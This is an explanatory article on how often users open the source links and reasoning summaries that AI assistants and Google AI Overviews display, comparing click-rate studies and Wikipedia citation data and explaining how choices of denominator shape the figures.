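# Whether users check the sources and reasoning that AI assistants show them

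## What users can inspect, and how inspection is measured

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are programs built on large language models that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Many of their answers come with links to web pages that the product presents as its sources, and with a display, usually closed at first, of the reasoning that preceded the answer. Google also places AI-written summaries with similar links, called AI Overviews, on some of its search results pages. Whether these features help people catch mistakes depends on how often they open the links and the reasoning, and on what they do next.

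Suppose someone asks an assistant whether two common medicines are safe to take together. The reply comes with three kinds of elements that each open something different: a line labeled "Thinking" above the text, numbered or named markers after some of the sentences, and a "Sources" button below.

Source links, or citations, are links in or beside an AI answer to a page presented as its source. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, selecting a citation opens the page, and pointing at it on a desktop computer shows a preview. The Sources button opens a list of the cited pages and other links that OpenAI considers relevant. Gemini has a similar side panel, which Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes as containing sources and related content. The same page warns that some responses have no links. A user who opens a link from either panel may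 therefore see a page that was not used in the answer. The controls can also change. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT sometimes put the Sources button inside a three-dot menu, which added a click.

Many current models write at length before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes this stage as breaking down the request and considering several approaches. The text a model writes at this stage is its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. Users of the big commercial products mostly see a reasoning summary instead, a shortened rewriting of the trace. Anthropic's *Using extended thinking*, a help page for the Claude 4 generation, describes a "Thinking" section with a timer in Claude's chat application. The section expands into a summary when the user clicks it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, written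 for software developers, adds that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the raw trace. When developers call the models directly, most of the newer Claude models leave out even the summary unless the developer asks for it. Google's develop⁠er interface also offers summaries of what Google's *Gemini thinking* calls the model's "raw thoughts", but only if the developer switches them on.

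A collapsed display hides its content until the user clicks a control. Such content is available on demand, meaning that it appears only if the user asks or clicks, rather than by default.

Opening a source link or a reasoning display counts as inspection, whatever the user does next. Verification is narrower and means comparing a claim in the answer with evidence to judge whether the claim is true. A source link can supply evidence from outside the model, because it usually leads to something another person or organisation wrote, whereas a reasoning display supplies more of the model's own text. That text is sometimes enough to verify an answer. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary lists the divisions: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, and 147 = 7 × 21 with no remainder, so the answer is 21. A reader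 can confirm the result by redoing each line, without knowing what happened inside the model. But for the question about the two medicines, a summary might mention a guideline the model recalled, and the reader would still have to find that guideline.

For some purposes, a reader also needs to know how faithful the displayed reasoning is, meaning how closely it reflects the process that produced the answer. Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Human oversight is a person's ability to notice that a system is wrong and to correct or stop it in time, though laws add their own conditions to the term.

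### From display to correction

A link or a reasoning display can help correct an error only if the product shows it and the user notices it, opens it, reads it, compares it with the claim, and then rejects the answer or looks further. Some users stop at each of these steps. The best measurements of where they stop come from studies of tutoring software, because those studies have combined click records with eye-tracking.

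Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, studied a program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint problems and gives students AI-generated hints. Under each hint was a button offering to explain why the student had received it. Of the 16 students with this version, 7 ever pressed the button, and 3 of the other 9 had never noticed it. For a second group of 20 students, the first page of the explanation opened automatically next to the hint, and a box asked them to reconsider if they closed it within 27 seconds. Fourteen of them went on to further pages, compared with 3 of the 16 in the first group. Students in the second group spent an average of 34.1 seconds per hint looking at explanations, compared with 6.6 seconds in the first. They looked at the automatic page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds the first few times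 it appeared, but for 5 seconds or less from the fourth time onwards.

The figure of 7 in 16 should not be generalised, because Bahel and colleagues deliberately recruited students who scored low on conscientiousness and on the enjoyment of mental effort. They chose such students because an earlier experiment, *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), suggested that they ignore explanations that would help them. That experiment used the same program without this selection, and 24 of its 30 participants opened an explanation at least once. Those 24 opened one for about three quarters of the hints they received. The experimenters had shown everyone where the button was, which largely removes the chance that participants failed to notice it.

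Opening an explanation is also a poor measure of reading it. The 24 participants who opened explanations in the 2019 experiment spent between 0.65 and 140 seconds per hint looking at them. A click log would count both extremes the same way. *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?* reports a similar result from a trial outside AI, which compared two ways of offering nearly 12,000 participants information about a study after it had ended. Between 3% and 6% clicked through to the study's protocol, depending on the group, and the median visit lasted about three and a half seconds. People spent about 25 seconds on the results page, which was presumably of more interest.

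Even when users don't have to click to see an explanation, it is hard to tell how closely they read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion with an explanation already on the screen, and chose again. The vast majority did not read every explanation in detail, and participants missed an attention test placed inside the text, though the researchers concede that they had hidden it too well. Accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after the suggestion appeared, so participants were using some of what they saw. The AI had agreed with the participant's first choice in every trial with the hidden test, and the researchers wonder whether people read closely only when it disagrees. If so, users would be unlikely to read an explanation closely when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

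A click shows that a user opened something, but not whether they read it or why they opened it. Wikipedia's footnotes serve the same purpose as source links in AI answers, and *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) logged readers' interactions with them across the English edition. Readers clicked references more often on short articles and on lower-quality ones. The researchers infer that readers mostly go to a reference when the article lacks the information they wanted. In a log, such a click looks the same as an attempt to check a sentence.

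Counting clicks can also understate how often users check claims, since a user can verify a claim without opening the link beside it. They may run a separate search, ask a pharmacist, run the code the assistant wrote, or already know the answer. They may also learn enough from a preview. On Wikipedia, hovering over a footnote number shows the text of the reference. Piccardi and colleagues recorded such hovers on 1.4% of desktop page views and clicks on references on 0.56%, so at least three in five page views with a hover had no click.

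### Logs, experiments and self-reports

Evidence about inspection comes from behaviour logs, controlled experiments and people's own accounts, and each tends to go wrong in its own direction.

Behaviour logs are records, kept by a website, an app or a browser, of what people do outside any assigned task. They can cover millions of visits. The typical error is to treat clicks as proof that users checked a source, and the absence of clicks as proof that they did not, when the logs record neither. The counts also depend on rules that outsiders rarely read. Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* defines an impression as someone seeing a link, and for some types of result the user must first scroll or expand the link into view. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025) explains that Google applies this condition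 to AI Overviews. Under Google's rule, a link inside a panel that stays closed is therefore not an opportunity to click, although another analyst might reasonably count it as one. In June 2026 Google began giving site owners separate reports on how often their pages appear in its AI features. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) presents these reports as a measure of a site's visibility, which is the first step in the sequence above and falls far short of verification.

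In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a display. This is the only one of the three methods that can show what effect a display has, and it lets researchers plant a known error and see who catches it. However, participants are often paid, know that someone is watching, and may have just had a demonstration of the button, as in the tutoring study where 24 of 30 used it. These conditions probably inflate inspection, though people who want to finish an online task quickly may read less than they would if the answer mattered to them.

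Self-reports can capture what the other two methods miss, such as a search on another device or a reason for not checking, but they are least reliable on how often people check. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) describes two problems with asking people about explanations. When offered a particular explanation, people tend to say yes because accepting seems to have no downside. An open question about which explanations they would have liked requires them to imagine a need they may never have felt, which researchers call hypothetical bias. Questions about past behaviour can also overstate checking, because "yes" is the respectable answer to "Do you check the sources?" and someone who once glanced at a list of publishers can give it honestly.

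### One week of behaviour, four click rates

Even when two logs record the same act, their results may look irreconcilable, because a click rate is clicks divided by opportunities to click, and analysts choose what counts as an opportunity. In an invented example, 100 people each use an assistant for 5 sessions in a week. Each session contains 4 answers, and each answer has 5 source links, which makes 500 sessions, 2,000 answers and 10,000 links in total. Eighty people never click a link, 15 click one link once, and the other 5 each open 9 different links, spread over 5 answers in 3 sessions. The total is 60 clicks.

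| Denominator | Opportunities | With at least one click | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link shown | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Answer | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Session | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Person | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The same data could accurately be reported as users ignoring more than 99% of sources or as one user in five opening them. The rates also change for reasons unrelated to users' diligence. If the assistant attached ten links to each answer and people clicked exactly as before, the rate per link would halve to 0.3%, while the other rates would not change. If 6,000 of the original links were in panels that nobody opened, an analyst following Google's rule would divide by the remaining 4,000 and get a rate per link of 1.5%. The rate per person can only rise as the measurement period gets longer, because a single click in a year is enough to count someone as a user who clicks.

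Averages also hide the five keen users, who account for 45 of the 60 clicks. Such a split is realistic. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), people could use an optional console to explore an AI's predictions. One group left it alone unless prompted, and the other played with it for so long that the session overran.

The Wikipedia data show the same divergence on a real site. Piccardi and colleagues define their main measure exactly. Let $C(p,s)$ equal 1 if a reader clicked at least one reference on page $p$ during session $s$, and 0 otherwise, and let $N(p)$ be the number of sessions in which someone loaded the page. The global click-through rate, taken over all pages with at least one linked reference, is

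$$\text{gCTR} = \frac{\sum_p \sum_s C(p,s)}{\sum_p N(p)}$$

The Wikipedia click rate counts each page once per session, however many times a reader views it or clicks its references. Over four weeks in spring 2019, the rate was 0.29% overall, with 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Averaging the rates of individual pages, which gives each page equal weight, roughly doubles the desktop figure to 1.1%. Of the 24 million cited web addresses, 93% received no clicks during the period. Yet *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), an overview of research on Wikipedia's readers, reports more than 14 million clicks in a month on some 35 million reference links, or about 0.4 clicks per link, which makes clicking look common. None of these numbers should be compared with a rate from an AI product unless the denominators match. The 1% often quoted for AI Overviews, for example, is a rate per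 visit to a results page.

### Explanations on demand before chatbots

Designers faced the problem of unopened explanations decades before chatbots, in expert systems. These programs applied rules drawn from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosis or financial planning, and could often justify their conclusions when asked. In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the experiments on these and related systems and concluded that users will not use an explanation if getting it takes "too much" effort. Users do want one when something looks anomalous to them, when they are trying to learn, or when they lack knowledge they need to help solve the problem. But a plausible wrong answer does not look anomalous, so it may not prompt users to open an explanation that could expose the error. Gregor and Benbasat advised designers to show explanations automatically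 where this would not get in the way, and otherwise to put them behind hypertext links.

Gregor's *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* reports a field experiment with 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. They used explanations more when they had to contribute to solving the problem, and this effect was stronger among users who had already explored the explanations during a guided warm-up. Users who used explanations more often also solved the problems better, but this may be because people who are good at financial planning are more likely to ask for reasons.

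## Google's AI Overviews: clicks on the cited sources

The 1% figure often quoted for clicks on the sources cited in AI Overviews comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation that bought a month of web browsing records for 900 US adults. They belonged to an online panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits from a register of home addresses, and they had agreed to install an app that logged the pages they opened in a browser on their registered phones, tablets and computers. Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that they made 68,879 distinct Google searches in March 2025, and that 12,593 of them (18%) produced an overview.

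The logs recorded web addresses but not what the results pages looked like, so in April Pew reran every search through a commercial scraping service. It saved the first page of ordinary results, the text of any overview, and up to three of the links the overview cited. For each visit to a Google results page, the researchers looked up the next address in that person's log. They counted a click on a cited source if the address matched a saved link from the overview, and a click on an ordinary result if it matched another link on the page. They counted leaving the browser for five seconds or more as ending the session. In the remaining cases, the person had gone either to another Google page or to a site that was not among the saved links.

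| Next step after the results page | Page with an overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Opened an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went elsewhere (by subtraction) | 65% | 69% |

The 1% figure is based on a small number of clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Pew team, reports a total of 91,121 visits to results pages. If overviews also appeared on 18% of those visits, there were about 16,400 visits with an overview and about 160 clicks on a cited source. Pew rounded to the nearest whole percent, so the number of clicks could be between roughly 80 and 250.

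### Adjusting for the type of search

In Pew's data, Google showed an overview for 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of searches of ten words or more, and 60% of searches that began with a question word. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website, but someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not need a website at all. Some of the difference in click rates, 8% with an overview and 15% without, might therefore exist even if Google had never introduced overviews.

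Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which models how the probability of a click depends both on features of the search and on who is searching. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that person $i$ clicks an ordinary result on visit $j$. The model amounts to

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 Q + \beta_3 V + \beta_4 L + A\,(\beta_5 Q + \beta_6 V + \beta_7 L) + u_i$$

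where $A$ is 1 if the page had an overview and 0 if it did not, $Q$ is 1 if the search was a question, $V$ is 1 if it contained both a noun and a verb, $L$ is its length in words, and $u_i$ is that person's own tendency to click. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click.

The estimate of $\beta_1$ is −0.6805. Since $e^{-0.6805}$ is about 0.51, the odds of a click were roughly half as high on pages with an overview. Without an overview, 15% of visits led to a click, which is odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. Multiplying these odds by $e^{-0.6805}$ gives 0.089, which is a probability of 8.2%. This is almost exactly the raw figure, as though the type of search made no difference.

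The interaction terms (those inside the brackets) let the gap vary with the search, so −0.6805 alone describes a search that is not a question, has no noun and verb together, and is zero words long. With the published estimates (0.1226 for questions, 0.1240 for a noun and verb, and 0.0194 for each word), the odds ratio is 0.54 for a three-word search with neither feature and 0.79 for a ten-word question with both. The 0.79 estimate is rough, because only the length term is clearly distinguishable from zero. But long questions trigger overviews most often, and for them the gap in clicking looks much smaller than a half.

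The odds of clicking varied more between people than between pages. The standard deviation of $u_i$ is 1.614, so someone one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average odds of clicking. The 647 panelists in the regression seem to have included a few people who clicked often and many who rarely did, much like the invented users in the earlier example.

Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. Two searches of the same length and grammar can still differ in whether the person wants to visit a website, and a regression on these variables can't detect that difference. The model also covers only clicks on ordinary results, so it doesn't test the 1% figure for clicks on cited sources.

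### How far to trust the 1%

Several of Pew's rules probably make the count of source clicks too low. Pew saved three sources per overview because, in April 2025, desktop screens displayed at most three unless the user asked for more. But 88% of overviews cited three or more, and Pew would have classified a click on a fourth source as another kind of click. On a phone, an overview could display no sources until the user tapped "Show more", so some of the visits in the denominator had no visible source link to click.

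The delay between the searches and the scraping may matter more. Google rewrites overviews frequently and varies them between users. Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged* describes asking Google one question in two browsers and getting two sets of three links with no website in common. If a panelist clicked a source in March that Google had replaced by April, Pew would have recorded the panelist as leaving for an unrelated site. If that happened with half the clicks on sources, the real rate would be about 2%. The delay also means that Pew must have misjudged whether some of the original pages had an overview. Random errors like these usually shrink the difference between two groups, so they are unlikely to have produced the gap between 8% and 15%.

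Pew inferred clicks from the next address each user visited, which could undercount or overcount clicks on cited sources. If someone searched again before going back to open a source, Pew would miss the click. When a page appeared both in the overview and among the ordinary results, Pew counted the click as coming from the overview, even if the user had scrolled past the overview. This could have happened fairly often, since Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most common sources in both places.

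Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025) note in *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* that their data exclude anything outside a web browser, such as searches in Google's own phone app, and may miss work computers. People may well check facts more carefully at work.

None of these problems is large enough to turn 1% into 20%, but because of them the 1% figure supports only a rough estimate of "a few in a hundred at most".

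### Google's reply

Soon after the study came out, Google told Search Engine Journal that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and that Google had not seen significant drops in total traffic to websites. Google did not say how the searches were skewed. The same article quotes Duane Forrester, formerly of Microsoft's search engine Bing, who objected that some 66,000 searches are a minute fraction of the roughly 500 billion that Google handles each month. This objection is weak, because the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. A fairer objection would be that all those searches came from a few hundred people with very different habits. Pew's margins of error for age groups, 7.9 to 13.7 percentage points, are too wide for fine comparisons between young and old.

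Pew stood by its findings. Aaron Smith, one of the researchers, told BBC News that they were "broadly consistent" with the work of web analytics firms, according to Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*. But the best-known studies by those firms measured clicks on ordinary results, so they support the drop in those clicks from 15% to 8% and provide little evidence about clicks on cited sources.

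Liz Reid, the head of Google's search business, gave the company's fullest answer in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025). She wrote, without giving figures, that total clicks on unpaid results were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning ones where the user does not quickly go back. In a later interview, summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said that overviews mostly eliminate "bounce" clicks, where a person opens a page, picks up a fact and leaves.

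Reid's claims and Pew's findings could both be true. Reid also reported that people were searching more. If so, the total number of clicks can hold steady while a smaller share of searches leads to one. Her definition of quality is also a poor measure of whether people check what an AI tells them. A user who opens a cited page, finds the relevant sentence and returns to Google after eight seconds has verified the claim, but Google would probably count that as a low-quality click.

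### An experiment that removed the overviews

Pew compared searches that had an overview with different searches that had none. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University instead chose at random which participants would see overviews on the searches that triggered them. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only desktop browser. Each installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

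The extension put each person into one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google's results pages as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted every overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure, so any difference in behavior between those two groups probably did not come from people guessing the study's purpose.

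Google showed, or would have shown, an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, the control group averaged 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, not counting advertisements, while the group whose overviews the extension had hidden averaged 0.61. Zero-click searches, in which the person opened no outside website from the page, made up 72% of these searches with the overview and 54% without it. When Google had no overview to show, the control group averaged 0.63 clicks and the other group 0.66, a difference well within chance. This is what one would expect if the groups differed only in whether they saw the overviews.

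*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), as revised in June, estimates that an overview reduces clicks by 39.8% and increases zero-click searches by 34.5%. The first draft, from April 2026, gave 38% and 33%. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the revised averages are 0.37 clicks with an overview and 0.62 without, and the zero-click rates are 73% and 54%. The number of participants stayed the same, but the number of searches in the two main groups fell from 70,132 to 68,089. The changes to the headline figures are trivial, and the revision's new analyses are of more interest.

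If overviews mainly prevented pointless visits, as Reid's claim about quality implies, the extra clicks in the group without overviews should have been worse than the rest. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that in both groups about 4 in 10 clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within 10 seconds without any further activity. Time on the destination site did not differ either. Google may define quality in some other way, for example by purchases, which the extension could not follow. But the study used measures close to those Reid described and found no sign of the difference she expected.

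The revision also reports that when the researchers swapped the groups after the two weeks, people who now got overviews clicked less than before, and people who lost them clicked more. The effect was concentrated in informational searches, where the person wants to learn something rather than reach a particular site or buy something. Removing the overview from these searches added 0.26 clicks per search. For other types of search, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero, though they had fewer searches to work with.

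In the April draft, hiding an overview from the top of the page raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, but hiding one from lower down had no effect. Because Google chooses the position, the difference might reflect the kinds of search involved rather than the position itself. Most of the additional clicks went to the first few ordinary results, and clicks on the top result rose from 0.12 to 0.23 per search.

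When overviews appeared, participants who rated their comfort with AI tools at 4 or 5 out of 5 made 0.14 fewer clicks per search than the others. When overviews were hidden, the gap was only about 0.01. People comfortable with AI therefore seem about as willing as others to open websites in general, but they open fewer when the page includes an AI summary. The experiment did not test whether the summaries were reliable.

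#### Satisfaction

People who lost their overviews did not seem less satisfied. In a survey at the end, both main groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, with no measurable difference. In the podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal conceded to Seufert that people might forget a small gain in convenience by the time they answered, up to two weeks later. Satisfaction in the AI Mode group was more than a point lower, so the survey could detect larger effects. That group also made only 0.36 outbound clicks per search, compared with 0.53 across all the control group's searches, but so many of its members dropped out or got around the redirection that the researchers treat its results as exploratory.

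Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether people got the right answer. A reader who believes a false summary can be just as satisfied as one who believes a true one. Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen checked the accuracy of what users saw.

### Why the two studies report such different click rates

In the April draft, 28% of searches that showed an overview led to at least one outbound click. Pew's figures add up to 9%, with 8% for ordinary results and 1% for cited sources. The gap is just as wide on pages without an overview, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people became much more willing to click between 2025 and 2026, or that one of the studies is wrong.

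| Led to an outbound click | Pew panel, 2025 | Experiment, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page with an overview | 9% of visits | 28% of searches | 3.1 |
| Page without an overview | 15% of visits | 50% of searches | 3.3 |

A threefold difference on both kinds of page points to who took part and how the researchers counted, and not to anything about overviews.

Differences in how the studies counted clicks explain some of the gap. Agarwal and Sen's extension recorded each click as it happened, on any unpaid link to an outside site anywhere on the page. Pew saved the page's links weeks later and had to look for the next address the person visited among them. When it found no match, it put the visit in the category of people who searched again or went elsewhere, which makes up about two thirds of all visits. Pew also looked only at the person's next step, while Agarwal and Sen counted clicks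 that came later too. Finally, Pew's rate is per visit to a results page, while the experiment's is per search. Pew's panel made 91,121 visits for 68,879 distinct searches, or about 1.3 visits per search, because people reload pages and come back to them. If each search in the experiment had also involved 1.3 visits, with at most one leading to a click, its rate of 28% per search would have been about 21% per visit.

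The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in participants and devices. The experiment excluded phones and admitted only people who had visited Google at least 10 times and at least 25 different websites in the previous 20 days. Pew's panel was meant to represent all American adults and included their phones. In the Wikipedia figures above, desktop readers click references about four times as often as mobile readers do. The published data don't show exactly how much of the gap each cause explains.

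It is less clear what the experiment implies about cited sources, because the April draft counts all outbound clicks together, whether the link was inside the overview or below it. The researchers later gave separate figures. Agarwal and Sen wrote in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that citations inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. Sen told Seufert that the share was 7 or 8%, based on fairly small numbers, and that this was higher than in Pew's study.

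Sen's comparison mixes two denominators, since Pew's 1% is a share of visits and the 8% is a share of clicks. As a share of clicks, Pew's result is 1 in 9, or about 11%, which is compatible with 8% given the rounding. Conversely, 8% of 0.37 clicks per search is about 3 clicks on cited sources per 100 searches with an overview. That is three times Pew's 1%, in line with the threefold difference between the studies. If "all clicks" includes clicks from searches without an overview, the rate would be closer to 10 per 100. On the simpler reading, which excludes those clicks, roughly one in ten clicks from an overview page to another website went to a cited source in both studies.

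A user who doubts an overview might also check it against an ordinary search result instead of a cited source. If every outbound click is counted as a possible check, the upper limit is 9% of visits in Pew's panel and 27% to 28% of searches in the experiment. Most of those clicks probably had other purposes, and the limit excludes people who checked by searching again. None of these rates can be compared directly with surveys that ask people whether they ever click on sources.

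When the overviews were hidden, 46% of these searches led people to at least one outside page, compared with 27% in the revised figures when the overviews were shown. In about one search in five, then, the overview replaced a visit to an outside page. People who made those visits had no AI answer to check, but they had the original text in front of them and could see who had published it.

### Compared with Wikipedia's references

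Wikipedia is the obvious baseline for judging whether 1% is unusually low. Piccardi and colleagues found that its readers clicked on sources in 0.29% of page views, so by this measure people opened the sources of AI Overviews about three times as often. The comparison is closer than most because both studies divide by views of a page that offers sources. Pew also counted clicks more strictly, since the Wikipedia rate includes clicks made at any point in the session.

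That doesn't necessarily mean they were more suspicious of AI. Searchers come to Google partly to find a website, whereas many people who open a Wikipedia article are already on the page they wanted. Wikipedia also keeps its references at the bottom of the page, often far below the sentence they support, while an overview on a desktop screen shows its sources beside the text. Piccardi and colleagues found that Wikipedia readers were more likely to click links near the top of the page.

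Length could account for much of the remaining difference. When Piccardi and colleagues matched short articles with long ones of similar topic and popularity, the click rate was 0.68% for the short ones and 0.27% for the long ones. Among 120,000 articles that had grown over six months, the longer versions also drew fewer clicks than the shorter ones. If people open references mainly to find out more, AI Overviews give them plenty of reason to do so, since the median overview in Pew's study was 67 words long.

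Wikipedia readers' clicks also suggest curiosity more than doubt. Readers were more likely to click references that included words such as "dies", "wife" or "family", and less likely to click those about awards. They clicked far more often when the linked site was itself what they wanted. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021) reports an average click rate of 2.47% for links to official websites, which Wikipedia lists in a box beside the article. That is several times the rate for references.

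Such low click rates matter less for Wikipedia than for Google, because Wikipedia does not depend on ordinary readers to check its sources. Its editors, whom Piccardi and colleagues excluded from their data, use citations to monitor the quality of articles. An editor who finds that a reference does not support the text can correct the article for everyone who reads it afterwards. An AI Overview has no page that readers can edit, and the next person to ask the same question may get different text and sources.

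## Chatbots: recorded clicks and what users say they do

AI Overviews usually cite several web pages, but most chatbot answers have no links to click. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimates that 6.8% of ChatGPT's answers to US desktop users had at least one citation in May 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Links Out Most On Travel Questions*. The share was 22.6% for travel questions, 13.5% for retail and 4.8% for education. The overall share had risen unevenly from about 1.3% in June 2025. Similarweb sells products that track how visible websites are in AI answers, and it describes all its figures as estimates and extrapolations.

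*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for 171,264 real conversations that 613 people donated for research. ChatGPT searched the web for 42,273 of its 690,754 replies, or 6.1%. The rate was 5.6% for xAI's Grok, 4.8% for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and 2.6% for Claude. All four searched more often over time, so these averages probably understate current rates. Even when the chatbots searched, some claims in their answers came from search results they had not cited.

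How often an answer has links to click also depends on the model. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to 2026 models through their APIs, GPT-5.3 searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Two chatbots could therefore have very different click rates per answer even if their users were equally careful.

At Similarweb's rates, a student who asks ChatGPT 20 questions about coursework would see links in about one of the answers. Even if the student opened a source whenever links appeared, they would do so for only about 5% of answers.

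### Visits from ChatGPT to other websites

In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) measured how often people went from ChatGPT to an outside website. They used browsing records that the audience-measurement company Comscore collected from US households' desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. When a user follows a link, the browser usually sends the new site the address of the previous page. Shi and colleagues counted a visit if that address belonged to ChatGPT, but left out sign-in pages, advertising and search engines. They treated repeated loads of one conversation as a single session unless more than an hour passed between them.

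Users made at least one outside visit in 5.4% of the 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of some 62 million Google queries. The monthly rate for ChatGPT rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7%, in a period when OpenAI extended web search from paying subscribers to everyone. The gap between the two services persisted within the same household, at 29 percentage points. Some of it must come from what people use ChatGPT for, since some requests, such as shortening an email, give them nothing to click.

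Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT made no recorded visit from it. That sounds like a settled habit of not clicking, but these households averaged only about seven sessions each. If every session had the same 5.4% chance of leading to a visit, the probability that a household with seven sessions made none would be

$$(1-0.054)^7 \approx 0.68$$

Light use alone could therefore explain most of the 74.4%. The other quarter of households made 168,111 visits, or nearly 12 each.

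The records don't show which link people clicked, or why. About a quarter of the visits that Shi and colleagues could classify went to a website's homepage, which would rarely help anyone check a particular sentence. Visits were most common when people were also browsing sites for programmers (13.6% of sessions) or academic research (12.9%). Some of these people were probably checking a claim, and others fetching a paper or opening a tool. The data also exclude phones and any visit for which the browser did not pass on the address of the previous page.

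For July 2025, the researchers could also count individual messages. Logged-in users sent 184,030, and an outside visit followed 1.3% of them. Similarweb probably missed many links in June, when it estimated that only about 1.3% of ChatGPT's answers had a citation. If both figures were right, people would have opened a source almost every time they saw one, which is not credible. If Similarweb did miss links, some of the growth it reports may come from better counting. If the true share of answers with links was closer to the 6.1% in the donated conversations, about one in five answers with links led to a visit. Even that may overstate how often people open sources, because some will have asked ChatGPT to find them a website.

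### Clicks on individual links

A leaked file that trade publications attribute to OpenAI counts clicks on each link. It was circulating in November 2025. Vincent Terrasi, co-founder of the content-software company Draft & Goal, shared it on LinkedIn, and Goodwin summarised it in *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* for MarTech, a marketing publication that the software company Semrush owns. For one top-performing web page, the file lists 610,775 link impressions and 4,238 clicks, a rate of 0.69%. The best rate for any page was 1.68%, and most of the others were 0.1% or lower.

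The click rate depended heavily on where the link appeared. Links in the main response were shown by far the most often but had a tiny click rate, while links in the sidebar and citations had rates of 6% to 10%. Users generally have to open the sidebar to see its links, so those who see them have already shown some interest in the sources, and the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that sidebars make people more careful.

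Another account of the file, in Search Engine Journal, shows how the click rate depends on whether conversations or impressions are counted. ChatGPT displayed the top web address in 185,000 separate conversations, which produced 3,800 clicks, or about 2%. Counting every time the link appeared within those conversations gives 518,000 impressions and 4,400 clicks, for a reported rate of 0.80%. The two accounts disagree on the totals for the top page, and neither explains the difference. Goodwin's article also doesn't say who leaked the file or how OpenAI defines an impression. The file indicates the order of magnitude of click rates for single links, but it covers too few pages to give an average for ChatGPT.

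Converting a click rate per link into a rate per answer requires knowing how many links an answer has. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, put 30 questions to nine chatbots in July 2025 and found that ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per response. If each link had the 0.69% click rate of the leaked file's top page, 100 such answers would receive about 7 clicks. At 0.1% per link, they would receive about 1.

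### Students and researchers

Ouyang and Narechania also watched 12 undergraduates use the nine systems. They asked the students to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but did not mention the references. The students interacted most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. The paper doesn't specify whether these are shares of answers or of links. Shares of answers are more likely, because clicking 12% of 9.5 links per answer would mean more than one click per answer, and Ouyang and Narechania conclude that people rarely interact with references.

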